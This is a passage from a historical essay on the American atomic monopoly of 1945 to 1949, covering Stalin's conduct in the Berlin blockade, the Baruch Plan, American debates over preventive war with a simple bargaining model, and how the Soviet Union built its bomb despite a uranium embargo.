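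The Turkish Straits crisis of 1946 is the best early case for those who think that American power restrained Stalin. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said in old age that it was good the Soviets had backed down in time, because otherwise they would have faced a joint attack. The historian Eduard Mark has argued that Stalin probably knew how serious Truman was from Donald Maclean, a Soviet spy in the British embassy in Washington. But Molotov did not say whether he had feared the atomic bomb or the war itself. The Americans had about ten bombs, and the Soviet Union would have had reason to dread a war with the United States and Britain even if they had had none.

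At least some of Stalin's restraint in Greece predated the atomic bomb, so the American monopoly cannot fully explain it. He gave the Greek communists little help and advised them against fighting, but he had already conceded Greece to Churchill in October 1944, nine months before the first atomic test.

### Eastern Europe

In all these disputes Stalin was reaching for something new. He gave up very little in the countries his army already held.

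In 1945 the United States wanted Stalin, above all, to allow freely elected governments in Poland, Romania and Bulgaria. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, went to London in September for the first postwar meeting of foreign ministers, hoping that the bomb would make the Russians easier to deal with. At a reception, Molotov asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket. Byrnes joked that if Molotov didn't stop stalling, he would pull one out of his hip pocket and let him have it. Molotov laughed but conceded nothing. Holloway reads Molotov's conduct in London as deliberate policy. Stalin feared that the Americans would use the bomb to put pressure on him, and he was determined to show that pressure would fail. That December he recommended "tenacity and steadfastness" to his colleagues.

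Three months after the London meeting, Byrnes gave way. In Moscow he agreed to recognise the Romanian and Bulgarian governments if they added a few ministers from other parties. Communists then rigged an election in Poland in January 1947, pushed their rivals out in Hungary during the same year, and took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948. The American monopoly prevented none of this. Truman had not tried very hard to use it for that purpose, and according to Holloway he never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with atomic attack.

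In the spring of 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson thought of the bomb as a master card in dealing with Moscow. But on 11 September, as Byrnes was starting work in London, Stimson urged Truman to approach the Russians directly about controlling atomic energy. He wrote that Soviet suspicion would grow if the United States just kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip".

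### The Berlin blockade

Soviet policy hardened in 1947 and 1948, while the American stockpile grew from about a dozen bombs to fifty. Stalin had told the French and Italian communists to cooperate with their governments, but in the autumn of 1947 he told them to stop. Western plans for Germany caused the change. The Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe, depended on a German recovery, and from February 1948 the Western powers were meeting in London to combine their occupation zones into a West German state. On 18 June they announced a new currency for those zones. The Soviet authorities halted road traffic to Berlin the next day, and on 24 June they cut the railways and waterways. The western half of the city, with two million people, lay more than a hundred miles inside the Soviet zone.

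Stalin wanted the Western powers to drop the plan for a West German state or, failing that, to leave Berlin. He told their ambassadors on 3 August that if plans for a German government went ahead, there would be nothing left to discuss.

Avey asks why Stalin blockaded Berlin when Soviet physicists were about a year away from a working bomb. A government that feared the American monopoly should have waited for it to end before applying pressure. Stalin acted sooner because, by the time he had a bomb, the Ruhr's coal and steel would belong to a state allied with the United States, and the bomb would not bring them back. Molotov said on the eve of the blockade that to lose in Germany would be to have lost the last war. A monopoly is therefore least likely to deter a rival who believes that waiting will weaken his position in other ways, even if he expects to have the weapon soon.

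Having started the crisis, Stalin kept it small. Avey assembles the signs:

- The Soviet authorities had harassed traffic for months before cutting it, which let them see how the Americans would react.
- They left the air corridors open. Soviet officers went on working with Western ones at the Berlin Air Safety Center, so they were helping to run the airlift that defeated the blockade. Jamming the airlift's radar would have hurt it badly without a shot.
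- They let food and coal from the Soviet zone into western Berlin. American military intelligence judged in October 1948 that most of the city's needs were still coming that way.
- The Soviet army in Germany made no preparations for a campaign.

The Americans were careful too. General Lucius Clay, their military governor, wanted to send an armed convoy up the motorway to Berlin, but Truman chose to supply the city by air. On 15 July his government announced it would send sixty B-29s, the type of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, to Britain. Holloway calls their dispatch the most overt use of the bomb in support of American foreign policy in these years. But the aircraft sent could not carry atomic bombs, and no atomic bombs left the United States. A week later Truman told David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" and that its victims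 were women, children and unarmed people.

There is no sign that the bombers changed Soviet policy. Avey thinks that Stalin probably knew they were not equipped for atomic bombs, and that he already expected the Americans to use the bomb if it came to war, so he learned nothing new from the flight. On 30 June, before the Americans had announced anything, the Soviet Politburo had approved new air defences, chiefly for Moscow. The historian Victor Gobarev thinks its members were worried about an atomic attack if the Berlin crisis worsened.

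Stalin lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949 in return for a meeting of foreign ministers, which confirmed the Western powers' access to Berlin more clearly than any earlier agreement had. The West German state was founded the same month. Stalin had accepted defeat on every point without fighting, in the only crisis of the period that he had chosen.

### Did the bomb restrain Stalin?

Avey argues that the bomb made Stalin cautious but did not stop him. A state with a huge army but no nuclear weapons, like the Soviet Union at the time, is dangerous enough to tempt its opponent to use the bomb, so it has to limit its aims and methods if it wants to avoid a nuclear war. That fits Soviet behavior during the Berlin blockade, when the air corridors stayed open and the Soviet divisions in Germany stayed quiet.

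Avey also shows that Soviet leaders were afraid of the bomb. In 1946 Stalin said publicly that atomic bombs were meant "to frighten those with weak nerves", but in private he called the bomb a powerful thing, and in 1950 he worried that a few of them could destroy Moscow. Andrei Gromyko, later foreign minister, recalled the general staff with their heads in their hands, counting how many Soviet cities ten or fifteen bombs could destroy. After the Soviet test in 1949, Stalin remarked that if it had come a year or eighteen months later, the bomb might have been "tested" on the Soviet Union.

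This evidence shows a general fear but doesn't record a decision. Avey acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response when they decided what to do about Berlin. Few Soviet documents on the crisis are available, and the chapter relies on American papers, historians who have used Russian archives, and the fit between the theory and what Stalin did. A different theory might fit just as well. Gromyko's story and Stalin's remark also come from people who had reason to make the Soviet bomb look necessary.

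Holloway accepts that the bomb made Stalin more careful about using force, but thinks it also made him less willing to compromise, because any concession might look like surrender to a threat. This explains, as Avey's theory does not, why Soviet diplomats were so obstructive in 1945, when their country was exhausted and the Americans were hoping for a settlement. Avey nonetheless ends by quoting Holloway's judgement with approval, and rejects only the idea that the monopoly tempted Stalin into taking risks.

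Others think the bomb made little difference. The political scientist John Mueller argued in the 1980s that the memory of the Second World War, and the prospect of another long war against American industry, would have been enough to keep Soviet leaders from attacking the West. Preble and Ruiz's scepticism about nuclear superiority is consistent with this view. The sceptics have a strong case on the biggest question, whether the bomb saved western Europe from invasion. Gobarev found in the Russian archives that Soviet forces in Germany had never received orders to prepare an attack on the Western armies, and few senior American officials at the time expected a deliberate one, so there may have been no attack to deter.

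Stalin's actions after the monopoly ended are another check on what it achieved. On 24 September 1949, less than a month after the Soviet test, the Politburo told Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, not to attack the South. In January 1950 Stalin changed his mind. Holloway doubts that the new bomb was the reason. By the end of December 1949 the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for only its second and third bombs, and when Kim came to Moscow that spring Stalin told him that the communist victory in China had changed the situation. If Stalin was bolder in 1950 than in 1946, his own bomb explains little of the change.

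The sceptics seem right about invasion, and Avey and Holloway seem right about Berlin. Soviet officials had to decide each week whether to jam the radars or close the last coal routes, and those who expected any war to bring atomic bombs down on Moscow had good reason to do neither. The size of that effect is unknown. With a smaller army or a less exhausted country, Soviet officials might have been just as cautious or not cautious at all.

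### What it did for the Americans

The bomb's effect on American policy is easier to trace, because the documents are open. In May 1948 the Joint Chiefs estimated that conventional forces strong enough to hold off the Soviet Union in Europe and the Mediterranean would cost between 21 and 23 billion dollars a year. Truman capped the whole defence budget at 14.4 billion. Deaile describes the atomic air offensive as the alternative Truman could afford. Truman still hoped for international control and kept the bombs in civilian hands, but in September 1948 he endorsed a policy paper requiring the armed forces to be ready to use them.

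In April 1949 the United States joined eleven other countries in the North Atlantic Treaty and promised to defend western Europe, where it had about two divisions. Holloway thinks that the bomb gave American leaders the confidence to make such promises. The monopoly thus had its largest visible effect on America's own commitments. It let the United States promise more while spending less on soldiers, even though its bombers would have struggled to find their targets.

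### The Baruch Plan

The United States opened the monopoly itself to negotiation only once. In January 1946 Byrnes asked Dean Acheson, his deputy, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. Acheson turned to a panel led by Lilienthal that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. In March the government published their work, which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

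The panel did not think inspection alone could work. If each country ran its own uranium mines and reactors, inspectors would have to catch officials who were a few steps from a bomb and had strong reason to hide those steps. The panel proposed instead that an international authority should own or manage the uranium, run every dangerous plant, and leave only harmless work to national governments. Any secret uranium mining by a country would then break the rules, so nobody would have to argue about that country's intentions. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its territory would know that others had the same. The report contained no punishments. The panel expected a seizure to warn other countries in time for them to respond.

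Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier with friends in Congress, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch disliked being a messenger for other people's ideas and made two changes. Countries that broke the rules would face swift and certain punishment, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape it. Acheson thought the language about punishment added nothing to a treaty and would almost certainly make the Russians refuse. In 1946 most UN members voted with the United States, so the changes looked to the Soviets like advance permission for an American-led war.

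Baruch presented his version on 14 June. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working. In the meantime the Soviet Union would have to let foreigners survey its uranium deposits. Five days later Gromyko proposed reversing the order. All countries would sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, which in practice meant the American stock. Each government would police its own citizens, and the veto would stay.

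Neither government moved far. In July, during the talks, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. In December the United Nations commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan still faced a Soviet veto in the Security Council. In June 1947 Gromyko offered periodic international inspection of plants that governments would still own. American officials judged this too weak, for the reasons Lilienthal's panel had given the year before.

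Baruch probably did not wreck an achievable agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb on 20 August 1945, and it is hard to imagine him opening Soviet territory to foreign managers on any terms. Preble, again following Craig and Radchenko, adds that after newspapers exposed a Soviet spy ring in early 1946, Truman could hardly have persuaded Americans to give up an expensive weapon in exchange for Stalin's word. Even without Baruch's changes, the monopoly would have left both sides with a commitment problem, because each had to trust the other when it was itself weakest. The Soviet Union had to give up its chance of a bomb while the Americans still had theirs, and the Americans had to give up theirs while Soviet scientists might be working in secret.

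The American atomic monopoly turned out to be harder to bargain with than a lead had been at the Washington conference of 1921. Charles Evans Hughes knew from intercepted telegrams what Japan would accept, but he also had something to trade. The United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships, and each could count the others' ships from the dockside and scrap some of its own without becoming helpless. In 1946 only the United States had atomic weapons, so the Soviet Union had nothing of the same kind to give up, and there was no halfway point like the 10 to 10 to 6 ratio agreed in Washington.

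In 1950 Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who had sat on Lilienthal's panel, called the belief that the United States could make itself safe by staying technically ahead in nuclear weapons "a most deadly illusion". Norris (2013) quotes the phrase in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* and observes that the United States kept pursuing the illusion year after year.

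## Why the United States did not attack first, 1945 to 1954

If staying ahead could not keep the United States safe, attacking first might have stopped the Soviet Union from catching up. After 1945, several well-placed people proposed such an attack or the threat of one. Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower both refused, although Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, once put in writing part of the case for attacking. Their refusal needs explaining because both men expected the Soviet Union to become more dangerous.

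### The arithmetic of attacking early

The political scientist James Fearon explained the commitment problem behind preventive war in a 1995 article, and Robert Powell developed the argument in 2006. A simplified version can be shown in a few lines of arithmetic.

Suppose a leader and a rival must divide something they both want, such as influence over Europe, in each of two periods. The whole is worth 1 in each period. If they fight now, the winner takes everything in both periods. The leader wins a war with probability p1 now and p2 after the rival has caught up. Fighting reduces the leader's total by cL and the rival's by cR.

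War now is worth 2·p1 − cL to the leader. If the leader keeps the peace, the rival catches up and can then expect 1 − p2 − cR from fighting over the second period's prize. It will refuse any offer below that, so the leader can get at most p2 + cR in that period. In the first period the rival is weak and might give up the whole prize to avoid a war. The best peaceful bargain is therefore worth 1 + p2 + cR to the leader, who gains by attacking only if 2·p1 − cL is greater.

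| | p1 | p2 | cL | cR | War now | Best peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong leader, cheap war | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Weaker leader, cheap war | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Strong leader, costly war | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

In the top row the leader attacks, although both sides would prefer a bargain. War leaves the leader with 1.7 and the rival with 0.1, so both would gain from a split of 1.75 for the leader and 0.25 for the rival. But the leader can get no more than 1 in the first period, so the rival would have to hand over 0.75 in the second, keeping 0.25 when it could get 0.5 by fighting. The leader has no reason to believe even a sincere promise to do this, which is the commitment problem.

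Waiting becomes the better choice if p1 falls below 0.8 or cL rises above 0.3, with the other values in the top row unchanged. These are small changes. A leader with a 75 per cent chance of winning today and a 40 per cent chance tomorrow should still wait.

The model omits some things that mattered a great deal in practice. It assumes that a victory lasts. If the loser could recover, so that winning now secured only 0.7 of the second period's prize, war in the top row would be worth 1.43 and the leader would wait. The model also assumes that the leader knows both probabilities, which in reality are guesses about foreign laboratories and armies, and that the rival is certain to press its advantage when it gets one. Allies, voters and scruples can enter only as part of cL. Finally, the model gives war the same cost in both periods, although a war between two atomic powers would be far worse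 than one in which only one side had the bomb.

### Proposals to attack

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell went to prison in 1918 for writing against the First World War. After Hiroshima, he argued that the United States should use its monopoly to press the Soviet Union into a world government, threatening war and fighting one if the threat failed. Blackwell, in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, a review of the political scientist George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly*, calls this a utilitarian calculation that a one-sided atomic war would be terrible but would prevent a general war in which both sides had such weapons. Russell wanted America to be the enforcer because he thought it less imperialistic than other powers, but he recognized that a country decent enough for the job would be reluctant to destroy Soviet cities. Once the Soviet Union had the bomb, he called for accommodation.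 Critics found the change of mind scandalous, but Quester thinks it may have been logical, and the arithmetic supports this view, since an attack that is worthwhile when p1 is high can be irrational when it is low.

In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, privately told Lewis Douglas, the American ambassador in London, that the West should order the Soviet Union out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to raze Soviet cities if Stalin refused. Churchill hoped to get what he wanted without a war. But his demand would not have solved the commitment problem, because a Soviet army that withdrew to the Polish frontier could come back, and Soviet physicists could go on building a bomb. Russell's demand was much more ambitious, but it did address the bomb, which would make the Soviet Union stronger.

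General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, sought the same goal by simpler means. In January 1946 he wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and it would destroy the capacity of any that tried.

Other American officers came to the idea of attacking first through bombing theory. Gentile (2000) explains in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* that airmen believed no defence could stop every bomber in a large raid, so the best protection was to destroy the enemy's bombers before they took off. Many also assumed that Soviet commanders reasoned the same way and would open a war with a surprise attack on American cities.

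This thinking reached the White House. A board under Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied the results of the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini for the Joint Chiefs. In its final report, in December 1947, the board urged the country to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression" so that the armed forces could strike before an enemy did them serious harm. When the Joint Chiefs sent the report to Truman, they bracketed the paragraphs on this proposal and noted that only the president could make such a change, but they did not argue against it. James Forrestal, the defence secretary, attached a letter about legislation that would make it the president's duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Retaliation normally comes after an attack, and Gentile thinks Forrestal was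 hedging.

Gentile calls all of these proposals "preventive war", but they differ. The Bikini board wanted permission to hit an enemy who was preparing to strike, which is close to pre-emption. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, a member of the board, went further in a secret memorandum of April 1948 and strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with atomic bombs. General Orvil Anderson rejected the distinction between preventive war and self-defence. In 1947 he wrote, in an official survey of the bombing of Japan, that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended to destroy America, so destroying that force first is self-defence. The same reasoning would have justified a Soviet attack on Strategic Air Command at any time after its creation.

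The argument became public in the summer of 1950, while American troops were losing ground in Korea. In August, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, told an audience at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should be ready to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Days later Anderson, by then commandant of the Air War College, recommended preventive war to a newspaper reporter and said that, if ordered, he could break up the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week.

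It is hard to say how many Americans agreed with them. Bernard Brodie, an early theorist of nuclear strategy, later wrote that until about 1950 preventive war was a live issue for "a very small but earnest minority". Quester lists Groves, General Curtis LeMay and the mathematician John von Neumann among the advocates, but he found few who spoke publicly. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study that a University of Maryland scholar wrote for the Pentagon, concludes that Americans never seriously contemplated preventive war during the monopoly. Gentile's documents suggest that this is too strong, because the Joint Chiefs did present a version of the idea to the president, though no government body adopted it.

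### Truman's answer

On 1 September 1950 Truman told a national radio and television audience that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, not of free countries. He later wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." On the day of the speech, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, suspended Anderson from his command. Matthews kept his job until the following summer, when Truman made him ambassador to Ireland.

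His advisers had already examined the question at more length in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy that Truman received in April 1950. The team that wrote it, led by Paul Nitze, the head of policy planning at the State Department, considered four courses: carrying on as before, retreating into isolation, going to war, and building up the West's strength much faster. Supporters of war said that the Soviet Union was already at war with the West in all but name, and that free countries would probably never mobilise properly except in a real war. Nitze's team called this "a powerful argument in the light of history".

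Nitze's team rejected attacking first for reasons that match the terms of the model quite closely. American forces could start a war only with atomic bombs, and the bombs alone would not make the Kremlin give in, so p1 was lower than it looked. The Soviet army could still seize most of Europe and Asia, and the long war that followed would ruin the free countries the United States was trying to protect, so cL was high. Even a victory would not last, because people in western Europe and elsewhere would doubt that the war had been just, and Americans would struggle to build an international order on it. The team added that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" at home.

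NSC 68 ruled out preventive war but allowed pre-emption. It said the United States should try to strike first if a Soviet attack was on its way or about to land, because modern weapons gave such an advantage to the side that hit first.

NSC 68 also rejected Churchill's alternative, stating that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force the Soviet Union into agreements.

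However, NSC 68 aimed to change the status quo. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *Making Grand Strategy* (1999) that readers have mistaken it for a defensive paper. He writes that Nitze and Dean Acheson, by then secretary of state, wanted such a preponderance of power that the Soviet Union would have to pull back without a shot being fired, and that Nitze accepted that pursuing this would mean "taking increased risks of general war". NSC 68 rejected an attack in 1950 partly because the United States was not strong enough to carry one out.

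### Fear as the lead slipped

NSC 68 quoted American intelligence estimates that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 atomic bombs in mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954. The United States had nearly 300 in 1950 and was building more, so nobody expected the Soviet stockpile to overtake it by 1954. NSC 68 named 1954 as the year of danger because Nitze's team feared that the Soviet Union would by then have enough bombs to cripple the United States in a surprise attack.

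In *A "Wasting Asset"*, his study of American strategy from 1949 to 1954, Trachtenberg found that anxiety rose as the United States began to lose its nuclear advantage. A wasting asset is one that loses value the longer its owner waits, like a lease with a few years to run. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, for example, Nitze thought early in 1950 that war was considerably more likely than it had been the previous autumn, although the Soviet Union had hardly any bombs.

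The model helps to explain this. In 1947 the American bomber force was weak, and many officials thought a Soviet bomb was years away, so p1 was modest and p2 seemed remote. By 1953 the rearmament that Truman began in late 1950 had greatly strengthened the American position. The United States had more than a thousand atomic weapons and crews who could deliver them, while the Soviet Union had just tested its first thermonuclear device. An American general could reasonably think that his side would never again have so large an advantage in a war.

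Eisenhower saw the logic of attacking first. In September 1953 he wrote to John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If so, Americans would have to consider whether their "duty to future generations" required them to start the war at the best moment they could choose. The following spring a study group working for the Joint Chiefs asked whether the country should deliberately bring on a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a real menace. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this would be contrary to the nation's founding principles.

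By mid-1954 Eisenhower had decided against attacking the Soviet Union first. In June 1954 he asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government. In August he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war.

That December the National Security Council's planning board wrote the refusal into a draft of basic policy. The planners conceded that the United States could stop the growth of Soviet nuclear strength only by agreement or large-scale military action, and they described starting such action as unacceptable to the United States and its main allies. They also rejected "acts intended to provoke war". In a passage still in brackets, they warned that if Soviet leaders believed the United States was bent on war, they might feel forced to start one first.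 A later National Security Council report repeated the judgement on preventive war almost word for word.

The Joint Chiefs wanted a bolder policy. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1954) for 21 December, Dulles responded that "of course" they had ruled out preventive war. He then considered a harder policy of using the United States' remaining superiority to break China and the eastern European countries away from Moscow. He thought this would probably lead to general war, and that even if it succeeded without one, the Soviet Union would still have its bombs and America's allies would have deserted. He rejected an ultimatum against further Soviet expansion for the same reasons. George Humphrey, the treasury secretary, called preventive war "obviously out" and preferred coexistence.

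### Why neither president attacked

The shortage of bombs is a good explanation for why the United States did not attack in the 1940s. In 1949 the Joint Chiefs' committee estimated that even an attack on seventy cities would destroy only 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. Gentile notes that the committee also expected the attacks to confirm Soviet propaganda and stiffen the population's will to fight. But the shortage had ended by 1953, and the United States still did not attack.

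Western Europe was vulnerable to Soviet attack throughout the period. The Soviet army could overrun it in 1946, and by 1954 Soviet aircraft could also drop atomic bombs on it. If an American president had started a war, the French and the West Germans would have suffered most of the damage. Dulles repeatedly raised the loss of allies, and the planning board gave allied objections as much weight as American ones. Western Europe's vulnerability seems to me the strongest single explanation, because it applies to both Truman and Eisenhower.

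Officials also thought they had time. Groves expected the monopoly to last perhaps twenty years, in part because he believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. The Soviet atomic test in August 1949 ended that belief, but officials had another reason to be patient. The diplomat George Kennan had argued in 1947 that Stalin was more cautious than Hitler, and that the Soviet system would mellow or break up if the West stopped it from expanding. Dulles told the December 1954 meeting that he expected China to grow more independent of Moscow and nationalism to spread in eastern Europe. If he was right, the growing Soviet arsenal mattered less than the model implies, because by the time the Soviet Union was strong enough to attack, it might no longer want to.

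Alex Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025) is about Truman's own feelings. In *What You May Not Know About Truman*, a summary of the book, Wellerstein argues that the president believed Hiroshima was a military base and learned only two days after the attack that it was a city. Nagasaki took him by surprise. The next day he ordered the bombing to stop, and from then on he tried to keep the weapons away from the armed forces. When military leaders pressed him for them during the Berlin blockade, he refused. On this account, Truman's horror put a practical obstacle in the way of an attack, since a general who wanted to begin an atomic war in 1948 would first have had to get the bombs from civilians.

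The history graduate student Eric Ross finds that Alex Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* covers 1945 and the Korean War more richly than the years between, when an attack would have preserved the monopoly (Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*). Truman's record on atomic weapons is also mixed. He approved the hydrogen bomb, and in 1951 he let the military have a small number of atomic weapons, in what Wellerstein takes to be an unspoken bargain for dismissing General Douglas MacArthur. A more serious problem with explaining American restraint by Truman's aversion is that Eisenhower also refused to attack, even though in 1953 he approved a policy that treated atomic weapons as available like other munitions. Truman's revulsion may have kept the government from considering an attack while he was in office, but the United States probably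 would not have attacked even without it.

### Do democracies fight preventive wars?

Quester argues that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. The Office of Net Assessment's study likewise describes moral aversion to starting wars as probably the most important reason for American restraint. The political scientist Randall Schweller argued more generally in 1992 that only authoritarian great powers fight preventive wars against rising challengers. He thought that declining democracies accommodate democratic challengers and build defensive alliances against non-democratic ones. Scott Silverstone, another political scientist, traced in a 2007 book an American norm against preventive war that was powerful in the early Cold War and weakened in later decades.

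NATO fits Schweller's prediction that democracies do not wage preventive war. So does Britain before 1914, if a country where about two in five men had no vote counts as a democracy. British ministers never considered seizing the German fleet, although Fisher talked about it at dinner. Moltke did want war before Germany's enemies grew stronger, but he served an emperor, not a democratic government. Secret American discussions also provide some evidence. In 1954 neither Dulles nor Humphrey felt any need to argue that preventive war was wrong, probably because everyone in the room already agreed that it was.

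The United States had both moral and practical reasons not to attack, so it is hard to tell how much the moral ones mattered. Nitze's team gave the military objections first and then the moral ones, which it called "no less weighty". We cannot know what the team would have written if it had expected a quick victory with few losses. The United States was also a democracy when it firebombed Tokyo, though it was already at war then.

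Later American policy suggests that the norm against preventive war weakens when the war looks easier. In *Tailors to the Emperor*, Bacevich recalls President Kennedy's promise in 1963 that the United States would never start a war, and a similar one from President Reagan twenty years later. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, George W. Bush adopted a doctrine of preventive war and applied it to Iraq, a country with no nuclear weapons and a much weaker army. Schweller's claim concerns great powers and their rising challengers, so Iraq does not refute it. But the claim rests on a handful of cases, and in the most important one the Soviet Union could have taken Paris.

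## How the Soviet Union caught up, 1945 to 1975

American leaders who thought they could safely wait were counting on a long monopoly. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the war, and General Groves both expected it to last about twenty years. According to Krepon's *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, most experts expected the Soviet Union to need only four or five years to build a bomb, and they were right.

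### Building the Soviet bomb

In the 1930s Soviet physicists built Europe's first cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles, and by 1941 they had worked out much of what a nuclear chain reaction would require. The German invasion then stopped their work. A young physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that American journals no longer printed papers on nuclear physics and concluded that the Americans had a secret project. He wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942, according to the New York Review of Books. Soviet spies had already learned from a British report that a bomb was feasible.

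Stalin restarted the research that September under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, but on a small scale. Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the spies' reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. In April 1945 only 565 people worked in uranium mining in Soviet Central Asia, and donkeys and camels carried the ore out of the Pamir Mountains.

Hiroshima showed Soviet leaders that an atomic bomb would work. Stalin made Beria chairman of the committee that ran the new crash programme. "Ask for whatever you like," Stalin told Kurchatov, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (Holloway, 2004) reports that by the late 1940s the project employed hundreds of thousands of people, many of them prisoners on building sites. Beria reportedly kept a list of the leading participants, who would receive the country's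 highest civilian honour if the test succeeded and be shot if it failed.

Stalin wanted an atomic bomb quickly because he feared what the Americans would do with a monopoly. Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), a study based on Russian sources, quotes a memoir by Boris Chirkov, whom Stalin put in charge of the Central Asian mines. Chirkov recalled Stalin saying that the Americans expected the Soviet bomb to take ten to fifteen years and had built their strategy on that. Stalin thought they would need about five years to arm their air force with enough bombs to dictate terms, and he wanted a Soviet bomb by then.

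The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, which forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Kurchatov therefore needed uranium metal, very pure graphite to slow the neutrons, a large reactor, and a chemical plant to separate the plutonium. He started a small test reactor in Moscow on 25 December 1946. It held 45 tons of uranium from stocks that Soviet teams had found in Germany. The first production reactor, in a closed city in the Urals, reached full power in June 1948, but breakdowns forced a shutdown from January to March 1949. The plutonium for the bomb was ready in early August, and the test took place in Kazakhstan on 29 August. Holloway notes that the haste damaged the environment and the health of the workers.

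Spies supplied the design of the first Soviet atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the first American bomb in 1945. Yulii Khariton, the chief Soviet designer, admitted in 1992 that "our first atomic bomb was a replica of the American". His scientists still had to do a lot of work to check that the papers were genuine, and only a few of them knew where the design came from.

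The United States also published useful information. The Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project that came out days after Hiroshima, helped Soviet engineers choose a method of enriching uranium. German specialists, about 300 of them by the end of 1948, contributed less to the bomb than might be expected from their number. Nikolaus Riehl's group learned to produce pure uranium metal, but the Soviet authorities kept the Germans away from weapons design. Soviet engineers struggling with their enrichment plant invited some of the Germans to inspect it, but the visitors were astonished by its size and couldn't help.

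Estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet Union range from one year to about three. Holloway thinks Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it, and in 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design. Britain's experience also suggests that information was not the main constraint on building a bomb. Fuchs belonged to a British team at Los Alamos, so the British government had legitimate access to what he knew. But Britain did not decide to build a bomb until 1947, spent far less on it than the Soviet Union did, and tested one in October 1952, three years after the first Soviet test.

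### The uranium embargo

The United States and Britain tried to prolong the monopoly by controlling uranium. A joint agency, the Combined Development Trust, bought up rich ore outside the United States, and from April 1946 the Western powers restricted exports of equipment that might help process it. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, CIA historian Steury (2005) explains that analysts trusted this embargo because the Soviet Union had no rich ore, which was at least half uranium. Much of the Soviet ore contained only one or two per cent.

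Some of its ore was far poorer than that. Shamberg records that the Central Asian mines produced 407,500 tons of ore in 1949, which yielded 200 tons of uranium, about half a kilogram per ton of ore. No commercial company would have mined it, but Stalin didn't need to make a profit.

The Red Army also occupied countries with better deposits. Between 1946 and 1949 the Soviet Union obtained about 1,700 tons of uranium from East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland, roughly four times as much as Central Asia produced. American analysts knew about the mines of Saxony and Bohemia, which were probably a much larger source than the Urals deposits Steury emphasises, which the analysts had missed.

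The embargo made Soviet uranium more expensive but not scarce, a distinction that matters again in the debate over selling AI chips to China. It also gave Western officials a false sense of security.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

American intelligence made its first formal forecast in October 1946 and became less accurate as it learned more.

| Date of estimate | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
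|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Probably not before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, with a remote chance of mid-1950 |
| 24 August 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |
| 20 September 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

The July 1948 forecast went to Truman in the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948). The analysts issued the August 1949 forecast five days before the test and the September forecast three weeks after it. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, found that the analysts had so little contact with the scientific side of intelligence that their September forecast repeated the old date three days before Truman announced the explosion.

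With little information coming out of the Soviet Union, the analysts used prewar geological surveys to estimate how much uranium ore the country had, then worked out how large a programme that could support. The British reasoned in much the same way and forecast January 1951 for the first Soviet bomb.

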